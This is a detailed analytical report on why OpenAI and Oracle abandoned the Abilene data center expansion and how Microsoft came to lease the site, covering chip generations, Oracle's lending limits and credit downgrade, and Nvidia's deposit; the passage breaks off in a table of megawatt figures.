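Epoch AI writes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, and finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site 18 months from opening would have to be about six times as large as today's largest to be the largest when it opens. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

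The first campus and the expansion site, with Rubin chips, would together have exactly that much. OpenAI could have used all of Abilene for one very large training run. This casts some doubt on the explanation in CNBC's report, because building on adjacent land is one of the simplest ways to get a larger cluster.

With Rubin chips in the new buildings, however, an expanded Abilene cluster would have had to combine two generations of chips. If engineers divide the work evenly, the Rubin chips finish early and sit idle until the Blackwell chips finish. Engineers can give the faster chips more to do, but that makes a difficult job harder. This is a good reason to prefer a site with only Rubin, as Siegler reported OpenAI did. It may also explain why Oracle would have wanted more Blackwell at Abilene, since six more buildings of the same kind would have made a nearly uniform cluster of about 1.8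 million H100-equivalents.

The preference for larger clusters explains OpenAI's refusal to expand at Abilene only if the company then put the capacity in one place. The Decoder and the Reuters source both described a single site, but Katti wrote of "other locations". If OpenAI split the 600 MW among several sites, it passed up a larger cluster at Abilene for several smaller additions.

### Why Oracle didn't offer Rubin at Abilene

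Epoch AI expects Microsoft to install Rubin chips on the land OpenAI turned down, even though power would arrive no sooner for Microsoft than for OpenAI. So the wait for power did not by itself limit the site to Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI projects that Microsoft will use Rubin chips there. When it lacks details about a site, it infers the chips from who owns them and when the building opens. The inference is safe here. The new buildings are for "next-generation GPU architectures", according to Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Microsoft Campus*, and Microsoft was already receiving Rubin racks in August 2026, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted photographs of a delivery (ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026)). Microsoft would have little reason to fill a building with Blackwell chips more than a year later.

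OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete. One possible missing piece is that Oracle had already ordered Blackwell chips for the expansion. Siegler wrote that the project was "earmarked" for them, which could mean an order or just a plan. The one large order on record was for about 400,000 chips, and the first campus accounts for all of them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 in the last six buildings, and the first two hold about 100,000 more. No source mentions a second order. Oracle was also buying Rubin chips for other sites, and in October 2026 it and Nvidia announced plans to add gigawatts of Rubin systems to Oracle's cloud, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA и Oracle расширят инфраструктуру OCI на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

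The evidence is somewhat better for the design of the buildings as an explanation. Each of Microsoft's two buildings has 336 MW of IT power, while each of the six in Oracle's plan would probably have had 103 MW. A Rubin rack weighs about 1.8 metric tons, and ServerNews noted that a data center has to be prepared for such loads, so a building planned around Blackwell might have needed changes. Oracle disputed this in general terms on March 10, when it wrote that its data centers could hold several generations of hardware. There was also still time to change the plans, since Epoch AI had recorded only land clearing on the site by January. A redesign would have taken some months, which may partly explain why Microsoft's first building is due in September 2027 rather than in the spring. But nobody involved in the talks has publicly blamed the design.

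The explanation that requires the fewest extra assumptions is that OpenAI could get Rubin chips sooner elsewhere. A site with power at the end of 2026 could have started running them several months before Abilene. The wait for power would then have counted against the expansion whichever chips Oracle put there. This fits the reports that OpenAI wanted its Rubin chips at other sites, but it depends on the other site's opening date, which neither The Decoder nor Siegler gives.

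Microsoft accepted a wait that, on this account, OpenAI had rejected. Siegler suggested a reason shortly before the lease became known: Microsoft has many cloud customers besides the developers of the most advanced models, so it can use almost any data center and may care more about land, permits and power than about which chips it gets and when.

Price could also have been the deciding factor, but no source reports what Oracle asked OpenAI to pay. Oracle's price would have reflected the cost of its financing, which was already a sticking point in the talks, so financing could have affected OpenAI's decision even if OpenAI cared only about the chips.

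## The financing explanation: lenders' limits on Oracle

The wait for power and the newer chips may explain why OpenAI turned down the expansion, but they explain less clearly why Oracle gave up the site when it reportedly had another customer for it. Sources in a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal had named financing as one of two complications in the talks. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that some lenders were avoiding data centers that Oracle would rent.

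### How developers borrow against a tenant's rent

Developers rarely pay for a large data center with their own money. At the first campus, the joint venture that owns the buildings borrowed about two-thirds of what it needed. Its tenant, according to TBPN Digest (2025), is "investment-grade", meaning that rating agencies consider it fairly unlikely to default.

Bankers call this project finance. A separate company owns the buildings and draws on a construction loan as work proceeds. If it defaults, the lenders can claim the buildings and the rent, but they usually can't demand the whole debt from the developer or the tenant. Oracle therefore owes rent but keeps the loan off its books, as Vested Finance's *Oracle’s $38 Billion AI Debt Deal Signals the Next Phase* explains. Once the buildings are ready, the owner normally replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt and repays that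 from the rent.

These loans are too large for one bank to keep. The lead bank recruits others into a group called a syndicate, and the members sell parts of the loan to other banks, insurers and investment funds. In November 2025, about 20 banks were providing roughly $18 billion for an Oracle campus in New Mexico, an average of $900 million each, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). The four banks running the deal planned to sell the debt to others.

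A buyer of such a loan depends mostly on the tenant's ability to pay rent. In a comparison by the investor Tunguz, Microsoft had the highest possible credit rating, AAA, and its debt was 23 percent of its equity (what a company owns minus what it owes). Oracle was rated BBB, eight notches lower, and its debt was five times its equity. A developer can therefore borrow more cheaply against a Microsoft lease than against an Oracle lease on an identical building, and the banks can find more buyers for the loan.

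Oracle's credit rating did not deter lenders in 2025. In *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center*, Gardizy treated JPMorgan's loan for the last six buildings of the first campus as a sign that lenders were still interested. Oracle wanted six more buildings, so the expansion would probably have needed a loan of about the same size. By early 2026, however, banks had lent far more against Oracle's rent payments on sites in other states.

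### How an exposure limit stops a sound project

Banks cap how much they have at risk on any one company. Suppose a bank sets its limit on Oracle at $4 billion. It takes $3 billion of a loan for an Oracle campus, planning to sell $2 billion of that and keep $1 billion. If the sale goes quickly, the bank can lend up to $3 billion for the next Oracle project. If buyers hesitate, it can lend only $1 billion, so it must refuse a request for $2 billion even if it likes the site, the developer and the interest rate.

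The borrowers are separate companies in separate states, but they all depend on Oracle's rent, so a careful bank counts their loans together toward its limit on Oracle. Potential buyers of the loans also have limits, and many already own Oracle's bonds. A higher interest rate does little to persuade a lender that has reached its limit, although it can attract new kinds of lender. According to PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance*, banks have offered stakes in Oracle-backed construction loans to private funds that normally lend on commercial real estate.

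Banks can also keep a loan and pay outside investors to cover part of any losses, which is known as a risk transfer. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considered such deals riskier than usual when the loans fund data centers, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. The loans are concentrated on a few operators, and construction can fail or run far over budget. Matthew Moniot of Man Group, another investment firm, told the newspaper that the sums are so large that banks quickly start "choking".

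### Michigan loses Blue Owl

The first public sign of trouble involved a 1 GW campus that Oracle planned for OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, near Detroit. On December 17, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had walked away from a financing package of up to $10 billion for the campus. Blue Owl co-owns the first campus at Abilene and was Oracle's biggest partner on American data centers. It had several concerns, and negotiations with lenders had bogged down, according to Newser's summary of the report, *Key Backer Walks Away From $10B Oracle AI Project* (2025).

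Oracle confirmed the same day that Blue Owl was not contributing equity, and Oracle's shares fell. The project was otherwise "largely moving along as expected", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025). Blue Owl was an investor, not a bank near its lending limit, so its exit isn't direct evidence of exposure limits. But one of the owners most familiar with Oracle's leases had declined to take on another. Lenders also want owners to put in money that would absorb the first losses, so a developer that loses an equity partner finds it harder to borrow.

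Other backers did consider financing the Michigan data center. In April 2026 the bond investor Pimco was negotiating with Bank of America to help provide about $14 billion of debt, some of which it might sell to others, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026).

### The $38 billion of loans for Texas and Wisconsin

JPMorgan led a much larger financing for two other campuses, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin. By Vested Finance's count, banks were raising or negotiating $70 billion in debt for these two campuses and Oracle's new ones in New Mexico and Michigan, none of it for Abilene.

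| Campus | Debt | Lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | $23 billion | Group led by JPMorgan |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | $15 billion | Group led by JPMorgan |
| New Mexico | $18 billion | About 20 banks |
| Saline Township, Michigan | $14 billion | Pimco and Bank of America in talks, April 2026 |

JPMorgan found fewer buyers as it sold pieces of the $38 billion. A person familiar with the sale told Business Insider that both projects were fully financed and that the sale had been successful overall. The person said the slowdown came at the end of a very large offering and had not alarmed the bankers. But the person acknowledged that banks and institutional investors had grown wary of too much exposure to Oracle, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*.

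These statements are compatible, because JPMorgan could place most of the debt and still leave lenders little room for more. The Texas and Wisconsin campuses already had their financing, so the difficulty would fall on the next developer seeking financing for a project leased to Oracle, which in early 2026 was Crusoe.

The timing also fits this explanation. On February 4, Wallstreetcn's *Scared of being borrowed! Banks are eager to find a "buyer"* (2026) reported that banks were nearing their limits on lending to Oracle and were trying to sell $56 billion of its debt to insurers and private funds. That sum equals the loans for Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico combined. OpenAI declined the expansion around then, and Oracle gave up its plan for another customer about a month later.

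### Oracle's own borrowing

Oracle was also borrowing heavily in its own name, mostly to pay for chips and other equipment. By December 2025, some of its newer bonds were trading at prices typical of companies below investment grade, and a measure of its credit risk had reached its highest level since 2009, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025) compared Oracle to someone running up credit card debt to keep pace with richer friends.

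Bondholders sued Oracle in January 2026, alleging that it had failed to disclose how much more debt it would need for its AI data centers (Jain 2026, *Oracle's AI Story Is Under Attack*). Oracle's existing bonds had fallen sharply in price. Shareholders sued separately over the company's disclosures about the same building program, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither suit proves that Oracle misled anyone, but both gave it a reason to be careful in its public statements about its financing.

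On February 1, Oracle published a funding plan for the year. It expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion through a "balanced combination" of debt and equity, and said it needed the money to build capacity that customers including OpenAI, Meta and xAI had already contracted for (Oracle (2026)). The next day it priced $25 billion of bonds. Fortune (2026) reported that two Bank of America analysts, Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee, welcomed the plan because nervous credit investors could now see how much Oracle would borrow and when.

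Demand for the bonds was strong. On March 10, four days after Bloomberg's report on Abilene, Oracle said in its quarterly results that it had raised $30 billion within days from the bonds and from preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares. It described the order book as a record. It had not yet started the rest of the plan, which was to sell new shares gradually.

This success is the best argument that a lack of money did not end the expansion. If six buildings at Abilene cost about as much as the last six did, Oracle could in principle have paid for them with what it raised that year, but that would have put the cost on the balance sheet it was trying to protect. Bonds are also easier to sell than construction loans. Thousands of investors can each buy a small amount of bonds and resell them any day, while a construction loan is divided into much larger pieces among far fewer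 lenders, who take on the risk that the building is late.

Oracle also told investors in March that most of its newest large AI contracts would not require it to raise more money. Under those contracts, customers either pay for the chips in advance or buy and supply the chips themselves. This reduces what Oracle has to borrow for equipment, but it doesn't help a bank that has reached its limit on loans backed by Oracle's rent.

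### The Wall Street Journal's report

The most direct evidence about Crusoe came on April 23, 2026, about four weeks after Microsoft leased the site. Citing people familiar with the matter, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan and other banks had struggled to pass on billions of dollars in loans for data centers leased by Oracle, because lenders had hit their exposure limits. Some lenders were avoiding projects with Oracle as the tenant, which had pushed developers such as Crusoe to work with Microsoft instead, according to Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*.

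Lenders had also become cautious about Oracle itself, which had more debt and was burning more cash than its peers, and depended heavily on OpenAI. Morgan Stanley's credit analysts told the Journal that Oracle would need more than $100 billion through 2027 and early 2028, on top of the roughly $50 billion of funding planned for 2026. The analysts thought needs on that scale could "test the depths" of several debt markets.

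Oracle replied that its projects were on schedule and its funding sources were diversified. Like its posts in March, the reply was about the projects the company was going ahead with. Lenders can still decline a particular project when a company has many sources of funding.

In *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, the technology writer Ed Zitron, one of Oracle's harshest critics, concluded from Benzinga's report that the lenders' discomfort was "the reason" Microsoft ended up with the capacity. The report supports a narrower claim. It refers to "some lenders" but doesn't name them or give the date of any refusal to Crusoe. A refusal in February would help explain Oracle's withdrawal, while one in mid-March would explain only why Crusoe didn't go back to Oracle.

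The account also leaves out Meta, which was in talks with Crusoe before Microsoft took the site. Tunguz lists Meta's rating as AA-, five notches above Oracle's, so both companies Crusoe turned to had much better credit. This only weakly supports the Journal's explanation, because few companies can rent a site this large and nearly all of them have better ratings than Oracle.

### Oracle's credit rating falls

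On July 9, 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the last notch of investment grade, citing the scale of the company's spending on AI data centers. PPC Land reported that S&P expected cloud infrastructure to grow from 27 percent of Oracle's revenue to almost 60 percent within two years, making Oracle less dependent on its steadier software business. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so another downgrade could force some of them to sell their Oracle bonds.

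Oracle spent nearly $24 billion more than it took in, including capital spending, in the fiscal year that ended on May 31, and S&P estimated that the gap could widen to $42 billion. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in a leading index of American corporate debt, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. Moody's had a negative outlook on the company.

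Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst, put Oracle's debt in May at 3.6 times its annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. He expected the ratio to peak at 4.4, just below the 4.5 at which S&P could downgrade Oracle again. Oracle planned to spend up to $95 billion on capital projects in the fiscal year that began in June, and expected customers to repay up to $25 billion of it, according to an analysis carried by Euronext. Fitch, the third large agency, still rated Oracle BBB. It also tracks a version of the ratio that includes rents, so it still takes account of a leased campus that Oracle keeps off its balance sheet.

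Some critics thought S&P had been lenient. In September, Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that Oracle no longer deserved an investment-grade rating.

In Wisconsin, Oracle's credit rating affected its power supply as well as its loans. The state's utility regulator requires large data centers to guarantee payment for the generating capacity built for them, so that other customers don't pay if the data center leaves. Companies rated A- or better are exempt, and Microsoft's rating is well above that threshold. Oracle said in a sworn affidavit that it might have to post a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on its behalf, of more than $7 billion for the Port Washington campus, which could cost more than $100 million a year (Stan, 2026, *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub*). Because a letter of credit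 exposes the issuing bank to Oracle, it could count against the same lending limits as the construction loans.

In September, Oracle sent the developer of the New Mexico campus a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay rent payments because of events outside its control. The state land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans that summer. Prices fell that morning on debt for other data centers that Oracle was due to rent, then partly recovered by evening, and Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, according to Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*. Oracle said the project remained on schedule.

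The notice is hard to reconcile with Oracle executives' assurance in December 2025 that the company pays nothing until a developer hands over a finished data center. The New Mexico lease may have required the first payment on a set date, even if the buildings weren't ready. That requirement would protect the lenders, and Oracle's attempt to preserve its options would worry them.

By then the financial press was regularly covering Oracle's need for cash. In mid-September, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Oracle's $40 Billion Financing Plan Signals Risk as Debt Costs Rise* that Oracle was spending on data centers faster than its business could generate cash. In late October, Oracle said its capital spending would peak in the current fiscal year and the next, and pledged to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. On November 2 it announced a sale of bonds and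 shares for the full $20 billion (BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026)).

The terms were expensive. Oracle sold about $10 billion of new shares at $116 each, 11.2 percent below the previous Friday's closing price, and the bonds pay between 7 and 8.65 percent interest, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). In February Oracle had told investors that it did not expect to issue bonds in 2026 beyond that year's plan.

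All of this happened after Oracle had left the expansion site, so it isn't evidence of what lenders thought in February. But it does suggest that the lenders already avoiding Oracle had judged the risk sensibly.

### How financing and chips fit together

The Information reported that OpenAI and Oracle made separate decisions, and the two explanations fit those decisions well. OpenAI declined the expansion because it wanted newer chips elsewhere. Oracle then looked for another customer, but changing customers would have done little for a lender that had reached its limit on Oracle, because Oracle would still have owed the rent. A customer with steadier finances than OpenAI might have reassured some lenders, but it couldn't have enabled those already at their limit to lend more.

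The explanations conflict over whether OpenAI's choice was as free as Sachin Katti presented it. If lenders would not finance an Oracle lease, OpenAI could not have got the buildings through Oracle even if it had wanted them. The order of events supports Katti's account, since Oracle still believed it could go ahead for some weeks after OpenAI said no. But financing may have influenced OpenAI's decision through the price of computing.

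OpenAI's decision to take the 600 MW from another campus fits either explanation. Newer chips may have been available sooner there. The campus may also have been one of those in Texas or Wisconsin, which already had their loans, in which case Oracle would have needed no new money from the banks.

Lenders' limits probably made the expansion slower and more expensive to finance, but not impossible. Pimco's talks over Michigan show that large investors were still willing to consider an Oracle project in April. After OpenAI withdrew, Oracle had much less reason to pay extra for the Abilene expansion, especially since it had already leased enough space elsewhere to meet its 4.5 GW commitment.

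The anonymous sources may have had reasons to prefer one explanation. Anyone close to OpenAI would rather talk about better chips than about unreliable forecasts. Someone on Oracle's side would benefit from saying that another customer wanted the site, because that suggests healthy demand. They would have little wish to discuss lenders while bondholders were suing over the company's need for debt. Bankers with loans left to sell would want buyers to believe that the sale had gone well. They might also prefer to blame any delay on lenders reaching their limits on Oracle, since that implies that nothing is wrong with the loans. Crusoe would be more comfortable with a story about Oracle's credit than with one about the cooling failure at its own buildings.

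These are possible motives, and nobody has identified the sources. Bloomberg's first account, from March 6, is the least helpful to any one side because it reflects poorly on OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe.

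## Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft: how the site found a tenant, March 2026

When Bloomberg reported on March 6 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion, Crusoe had begun clearing the land but had no tenant. Nvidia had already put down money and brought in Meta as a possible tenant. Less than three weeks later, Crusoe had a deal with Microsoft.

### Nvidia's $150 million deposit

Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and began helping it court Meta, according to the people Bloomberg cited in an article carried by Insurance Journal. They said Nvidia wanted to make sure its own chips, not those of its rival AMD, filled the new buildings. Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and none of the companies has published the terms of the deposit.

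In commercial property, an owner who accepts a deposit usually takes the site off the market for an agreed period or gives the payer the first chance to sign a lease. The owner may count the deposit toward the rent if a deal follows; otherwise, the contract determines whether the deposit is refunded. Nvidia was looking for a tenant and had no reported plan to rent the site itself, so it most likely paid Crusoe to hold the site for a customer that would use Nvidia chips. The deposit would also have given Crusoe some cash to continue the project in the meantime.

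The deposit was small compared with the potential sale. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, equipment for the 672 MW that Crusoe now plans on the site would cost about $17.5 billion, and the deposit is less than 1 percent of that. If Nvidia stood to make $8 billion in profit on the equipment, a 2-percentage-point increase in its chance of making the sale would have justified the deposit, even if Nvidia never got it back.

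That calculation assumes Nvidia would have lost the sale if AMD's chips had gone into the buildings. Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere if other customers were waiting for them. But customers also need buildings with enough power to run the chips, and those take longer to build than the chips take to make. If the site had gone to AMD, Nvidia's customers would have had one fewer place to install their chips.

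The deposit at Abilene looks like an early and cheap version of the strategy Nvidia later used to secure other sites. The developer Hut 8 disclosed two 15-year leases worth $19.6 billion at a campus called Beacon Point, and the Financial Times identified the unnamed tenant as Nvidia, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Reported $50B Lease and the Nuclear-Powered AI Factory*. Reuters could not verify the report, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Nvidia also partnered with another developer, IREN, in a deal that aims for 5 GW of data centers and includes a $2.1 billion investment option, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia strategic partnership with IREN targets 5G Watts AI infrastructure buildout*.

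### Why Nvidia turned to Meta

Meta was an odd choice for Nvidia, which was trying to keep AMD out. In February, a few weeks before Bloomberg's report, Meta had agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD equipment.

That agreement may be why Nvidia acted. Meta needed somewhere to put 6 GW of AMD equipment, and the expansion site could have taken about a tenth of it. If Meta had approached Crusoe by itself, it could have chosen either company's chips. By paying the deposit and making the introduction, Nvidia could try to settle that choice before Meta signed. However, Bloomberg's sources did not say that AMD was pursuing the site, so there may have been no rival bid when Nvidia acted.

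Meta also had the money, with projected capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, and it was already working on large data centers in Louisiana and Indiana. Its talks with Crusoe were active on March 6, though Bloomberg's sources warned that the talks could change. Meta declined to comment.

*Microsoft In Talks To Lease Texas AI Data Center Site* (Suresh, 2026) gives a slightly different reason for Nvidia's involvement, that the buildings had been developed to house Nvidia chips. That can't have mattered much, since work there seems not to have gone beyond land clearing. Crusoe could still have changed the plans to suit another company's chips, which would have given Nvidia more reason to worry.

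### From talks to a lease, March 11 to 27

Microsoft first came up as a possible tenant on Wednesday, March 11, when The Information reported that it was in advanced talks to lease "hundreds of megawatts" at Abilene, citing one person with direct knowledge of the discussions and another who had been briefed on them. Meta was also still in talks. The Information estimated that setting up and running the site would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure included Nvidia chips, so The Information expected Microsoft to use them too.

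According to Suresh's summary of the report, it was unclear whether Microsoft had a customer ready to rent the servers. Oracle had needed one, but Microsoft had many cloud customers and its own products to run.

Bloomberg reported on Tuesday, March 24, that Microsoft had agreed to rent the project, which Bloomberg put at about 700 MW, according to Tiger Newspress' *Microsoft to Rent Texas Data Center Dropped by Oracle, OpenAI*. Reuters followed the same day. A Microsoft spokesperson told Reuters that the company had nothing to share, Oracle declined to comment, and Crusoe did not respond, as Babu reported. A source also told Reuters that OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed.

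On Friday, March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus with two buildings and its own power plant, "supporting large scale AI workloads for Microsoft". Bloomberg's 700 MW figure is probably the IT power of the two buildings, rounded up from 672 MW. Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's data centers as president of Cloud Operations and Innovation, said in the announcement that customer demand for AI was growing and that Microsoft was focused on "ensuring access to reliable and responsible infrastructure at scale". She didn't say which customers would use Abilene. Crusoe did not name Oracle, OpenAI, Meta or Nvidia.

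No source explains why Crusoe leased the site to Microsoft rather than Meta. Microsoft may have offered more or moved faster, or Meta may have disliked having its choice of chips tied to the site. Lenders' preference for Microsoft as a tenant would also have helped, although Meta's credit was strong too. Meta evidently had no objection to Crusoe as a landlord, because in June it signed deals with it for about 1.6 GW at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*).

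Nobody has reported what became of Nvidia's deposit. The deposit was meant to get Nvidia's chips into the site, and that will probably happen, since Epoch AI expects Microsoft to install Rubin chips there. But the deposit may have had little to do with it, because Nvidia used the money to support an approach to Meta, and Microsoft was already one of Nvidia's large customers. Microsoft could also use other chips, since none of the public terms commits it to Nvidia at Abilene. It launched its own AI chip, Maia 200, in early 2026, according to a headline in CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*.

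### The terms of the lease

Crusoe's announcement describes the buildings in some detail but leaves out nearly all the commercial terms. The word "lease" comes from the news reports and does not appear in the announcement.

| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Landlord and tenant | Crusoe and Microsoft |
| Size | Two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each |
| Power | A 900 MW plant on the site |
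| First power | Mid-2027 |
| Rent | Undisclosed |
| Length and renewal options | Undisclosed |
| Penalties if Crusoe is late | Undisclosed |
| Owner of the chips | Undisclosed; Epoch AI lists Microsoft |
| User of the computers | "Microsoft" in Crusoe's announcement; "Microsoft (likely)" in Epoch AI's data |

Epoch AI's cost model also gives a rough minimum for the rent. It uses a cost of $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except equipment, so Microsoft's two buildings would cost about $8 billion. If the lease lasts 15 years, like Oracle's at the first campus, Microsoft would have to pay about $540 million a year to cover construction. Interest, running costs and Crusoe's profit would be extra. The true figure could be much higher, because the model uses an average cost and few sites have a 900 MW power plant.

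Who owns the chips matters more, because they cost about twice as much as everything else. When Microsoft gets computing capacity from outside companies, it either rents an empty building and installs its own chips or pays to use chips the other company owns. Its $9.7 billion agreement with IREN is the second kind and covers cloud services that run on Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, according to IEEE ComSoc. Crusoe also has a cloud business, so it could in principle have supplied the chips at Abilene.

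Epoch AI's view that Microsoft will own the chips is more likely to be right. Crusoe said it would deliver buildings and power but didn't mention servers, and Bloomberg wrote that Microsoft would "rent a data center project". If so, Microsoft takes Oracle's place in the chain of contracts at Abilene, and there may be no separate company in OpenAI's position. Microsoft would have to pay the rent and buy the chips whether or not customers came.

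### From a pause to $50 billion in new leases

About a year earlier, in April 2025, Microsoft said it was "slowing or pausing" some data center construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*). Bloomberg later described the pause as affecting many projects.

By the end of 2025, Microsoft was short of capacity. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that "customer demand continues to exceed our supply", according to Channel Dive. Revenue from Azure and other cloud services had grown 39 percent in a year. Microsoft had added nearly 1 GW of capacity in the last three months of 2025, so the entire 900 MW Abilene campus equals roughly three months of growth at that pace.

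Microsoft's earlier pause probably made the shortage worse. A large data center takes more than a year to build, so a project it stopped in spring 2025 might otherwise have opened in 2026. Leasing was one way to catch up, because a developer such as Crusoe had already found the land and started work.

Microsoft committed nearly $50 billion to additional data center leases in its most recently reported quarter, and Meta committed almost as much, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). The largest cloud companies, including Oracle and Amazon, had committed a total of more than $700 billion to leases that had not yet started. Suresh noted that Microsoft's results for the same quarter also included $6.7 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. The two figures appear to differ because the $6.7 billion covers leases already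 on Microsoft's books, while the $50 billion is for buildings that developers had not yet handed over.

The Abilene lease is not part of that $50 billion. Bloomberg's March 12 count used filings for the quarter that ended in December, when Oracle and OpenAI were still negotiating over the site. Even at the minimum of about $8 billion, the Abilene rent would equal a sixth of that quarter's total. But Microsoft was regularly signing leases on this scale by then.

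### Who got the capacity Microsoft had

Microsoft was short of chips and had to divide them between Azure customers and its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told investors in January that the company did not want to "maximize just one business" and was allocating capacity to get the most value from customers over time, CRN reported. By July, Copilot was getting chips before Azure customers did, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

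Azure's growth therefore understates how much computing Microsoft could have sold. Microsoft could also lease a site without naming a customer for it, because Copilot could use the chips if no outside customer appeared, and Microsoft could rent them out if demand for Copilot fell short.

In April, a month after the lease, Microsoft expected to remain short of capacity through 2026, according to Futurum's *Microsoft Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Show Cloud Growth, With Capacity Still Tight*. The Abilene site would not ease that year's shortage, because its first building would not have power until mid-2027. Microsoft was betting that demand would still exceed supply by then, or at least would have grown enough to fill the buildings.

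### Building its own campus at Pecos

Microsoft is also building its own campus of about 2 GW at Pecos, in West Texas. Walsh announced it in Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI*, calling it one of the largest single additions of capacity in the company's history, and again gave customer demand as the reason.

The two projects have similar power supplies. Pecos will start with an on-site gas plant that Microsoft is paying for. The plant will be separate from the public grid at first, but Microsoft expects to connect it and the data center to the grid later. At both sites, Microsoft can start running computers without waiting for a utility to provide a large new connection.

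The main advantage of Abilene is speed. Crusoe offered to energize the first building there about 15 months after the announcement, while Microsoft plans to invest in Pecos over five to seven years. Part of the Pecos campus will presumably open well before that period ends, but Microsoft has not published a date. The drawback of Abilene is that Microsoft will pay a developer's profit and depend on another company's schedule.

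Pecos gives Microsoft more control than Abilene does. Walsh wrote that the company had designed the investment to let it adjust capacity as demand changed. A lease is normally less flexible, because the tenant owes the full rent even if it needs only half the space. Microsoft may have negotiated some flexibility at Abilene, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Still short of capacity in October 2026

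In April, Hood forecast capital spending of $190 billion for 2026, 61 percent more than the year before. Analysts had expected about $155 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that about $25 billion of the forecast came from higher prices for memory chips and other components, so not all of the increase would go toward more computing.

By October, Hood had lowered the forecast to about $170 billion, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the July to September quarter, less than analysts expected, and Hood attributed the shortfall partly to other companies delivering capacity late. Microsoft counts finance leases as capital spending, so a leased building delivered late lowers the figure for that quarter. The delays may also explain part of the cut to the year's forecast, though Herrera does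 not report Hood saying so.

Weaker demand is an unlikely explanation. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show Azure growing 48 percent, up from 41 percent for the fiscal year that ended in June. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure brought in $33.17 billion in the quarter, about $850 million more than analysts had forecast. Microsoft had never before published the figure in dollars. Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

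The shortage continued even though Microsoft had opened 24 data centers in the quarter, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending that quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Microsoft can order this equipment shortly before it needs it, but it has to commit to a building years before it knows what demand will be.

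Some customers have now made commitments that run well past the Abilene site's opening. By the end of September, Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue, 73 percent more than a year earlier, though that total includes software as well as computing. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, Herrera reported. That averages nearly $7 billion a year, which Anthropic owes however much computing it uses.

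These contracts make it less likely that Microsoft will struggle to fill the two Abilene buildings. The late deliveries that Hood described are the more immediate concern. Crusoe's buildings can't have been among them, because they were not due until 2027, but they could also be delivered late. Microsoft can't sell any capacity from the lease until Crusoe finishes the buildings and the power plant.

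## Microsoft's campus and its 900-megawatt power plant

Each of Microsoft's two buildings will have more than three times the IT power of a building on the first campus. Besides the 900 MW power plant, Crusoe announced batteries and a liquid cooling system for the site. The plant will burn natural gas, according to Crusoe's application for a Texas air permit, though Crusoe did not name the fuel in its announcement.

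As at the first campus, the cooling system is a closed loop. Pumps move liquid past the chips to absorb heat, then through coolers that release the heat into the air, and back to the chips. Many data centers instead cool by evaporating water, which uses less electricity but needs a constant supply of water. Abilene is in a dry region, so Crusoe is accepting a higher electricity bill to save water.

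### 600, 700, 800 or 900 megawatts

Press reports gave at least four sizes for the expansion. They are compatible, because they count different things and describe two different plans.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 600 MW | Most likely the IT power of the six buildings Oracle wanted (6 × 103 = 618 MW) |
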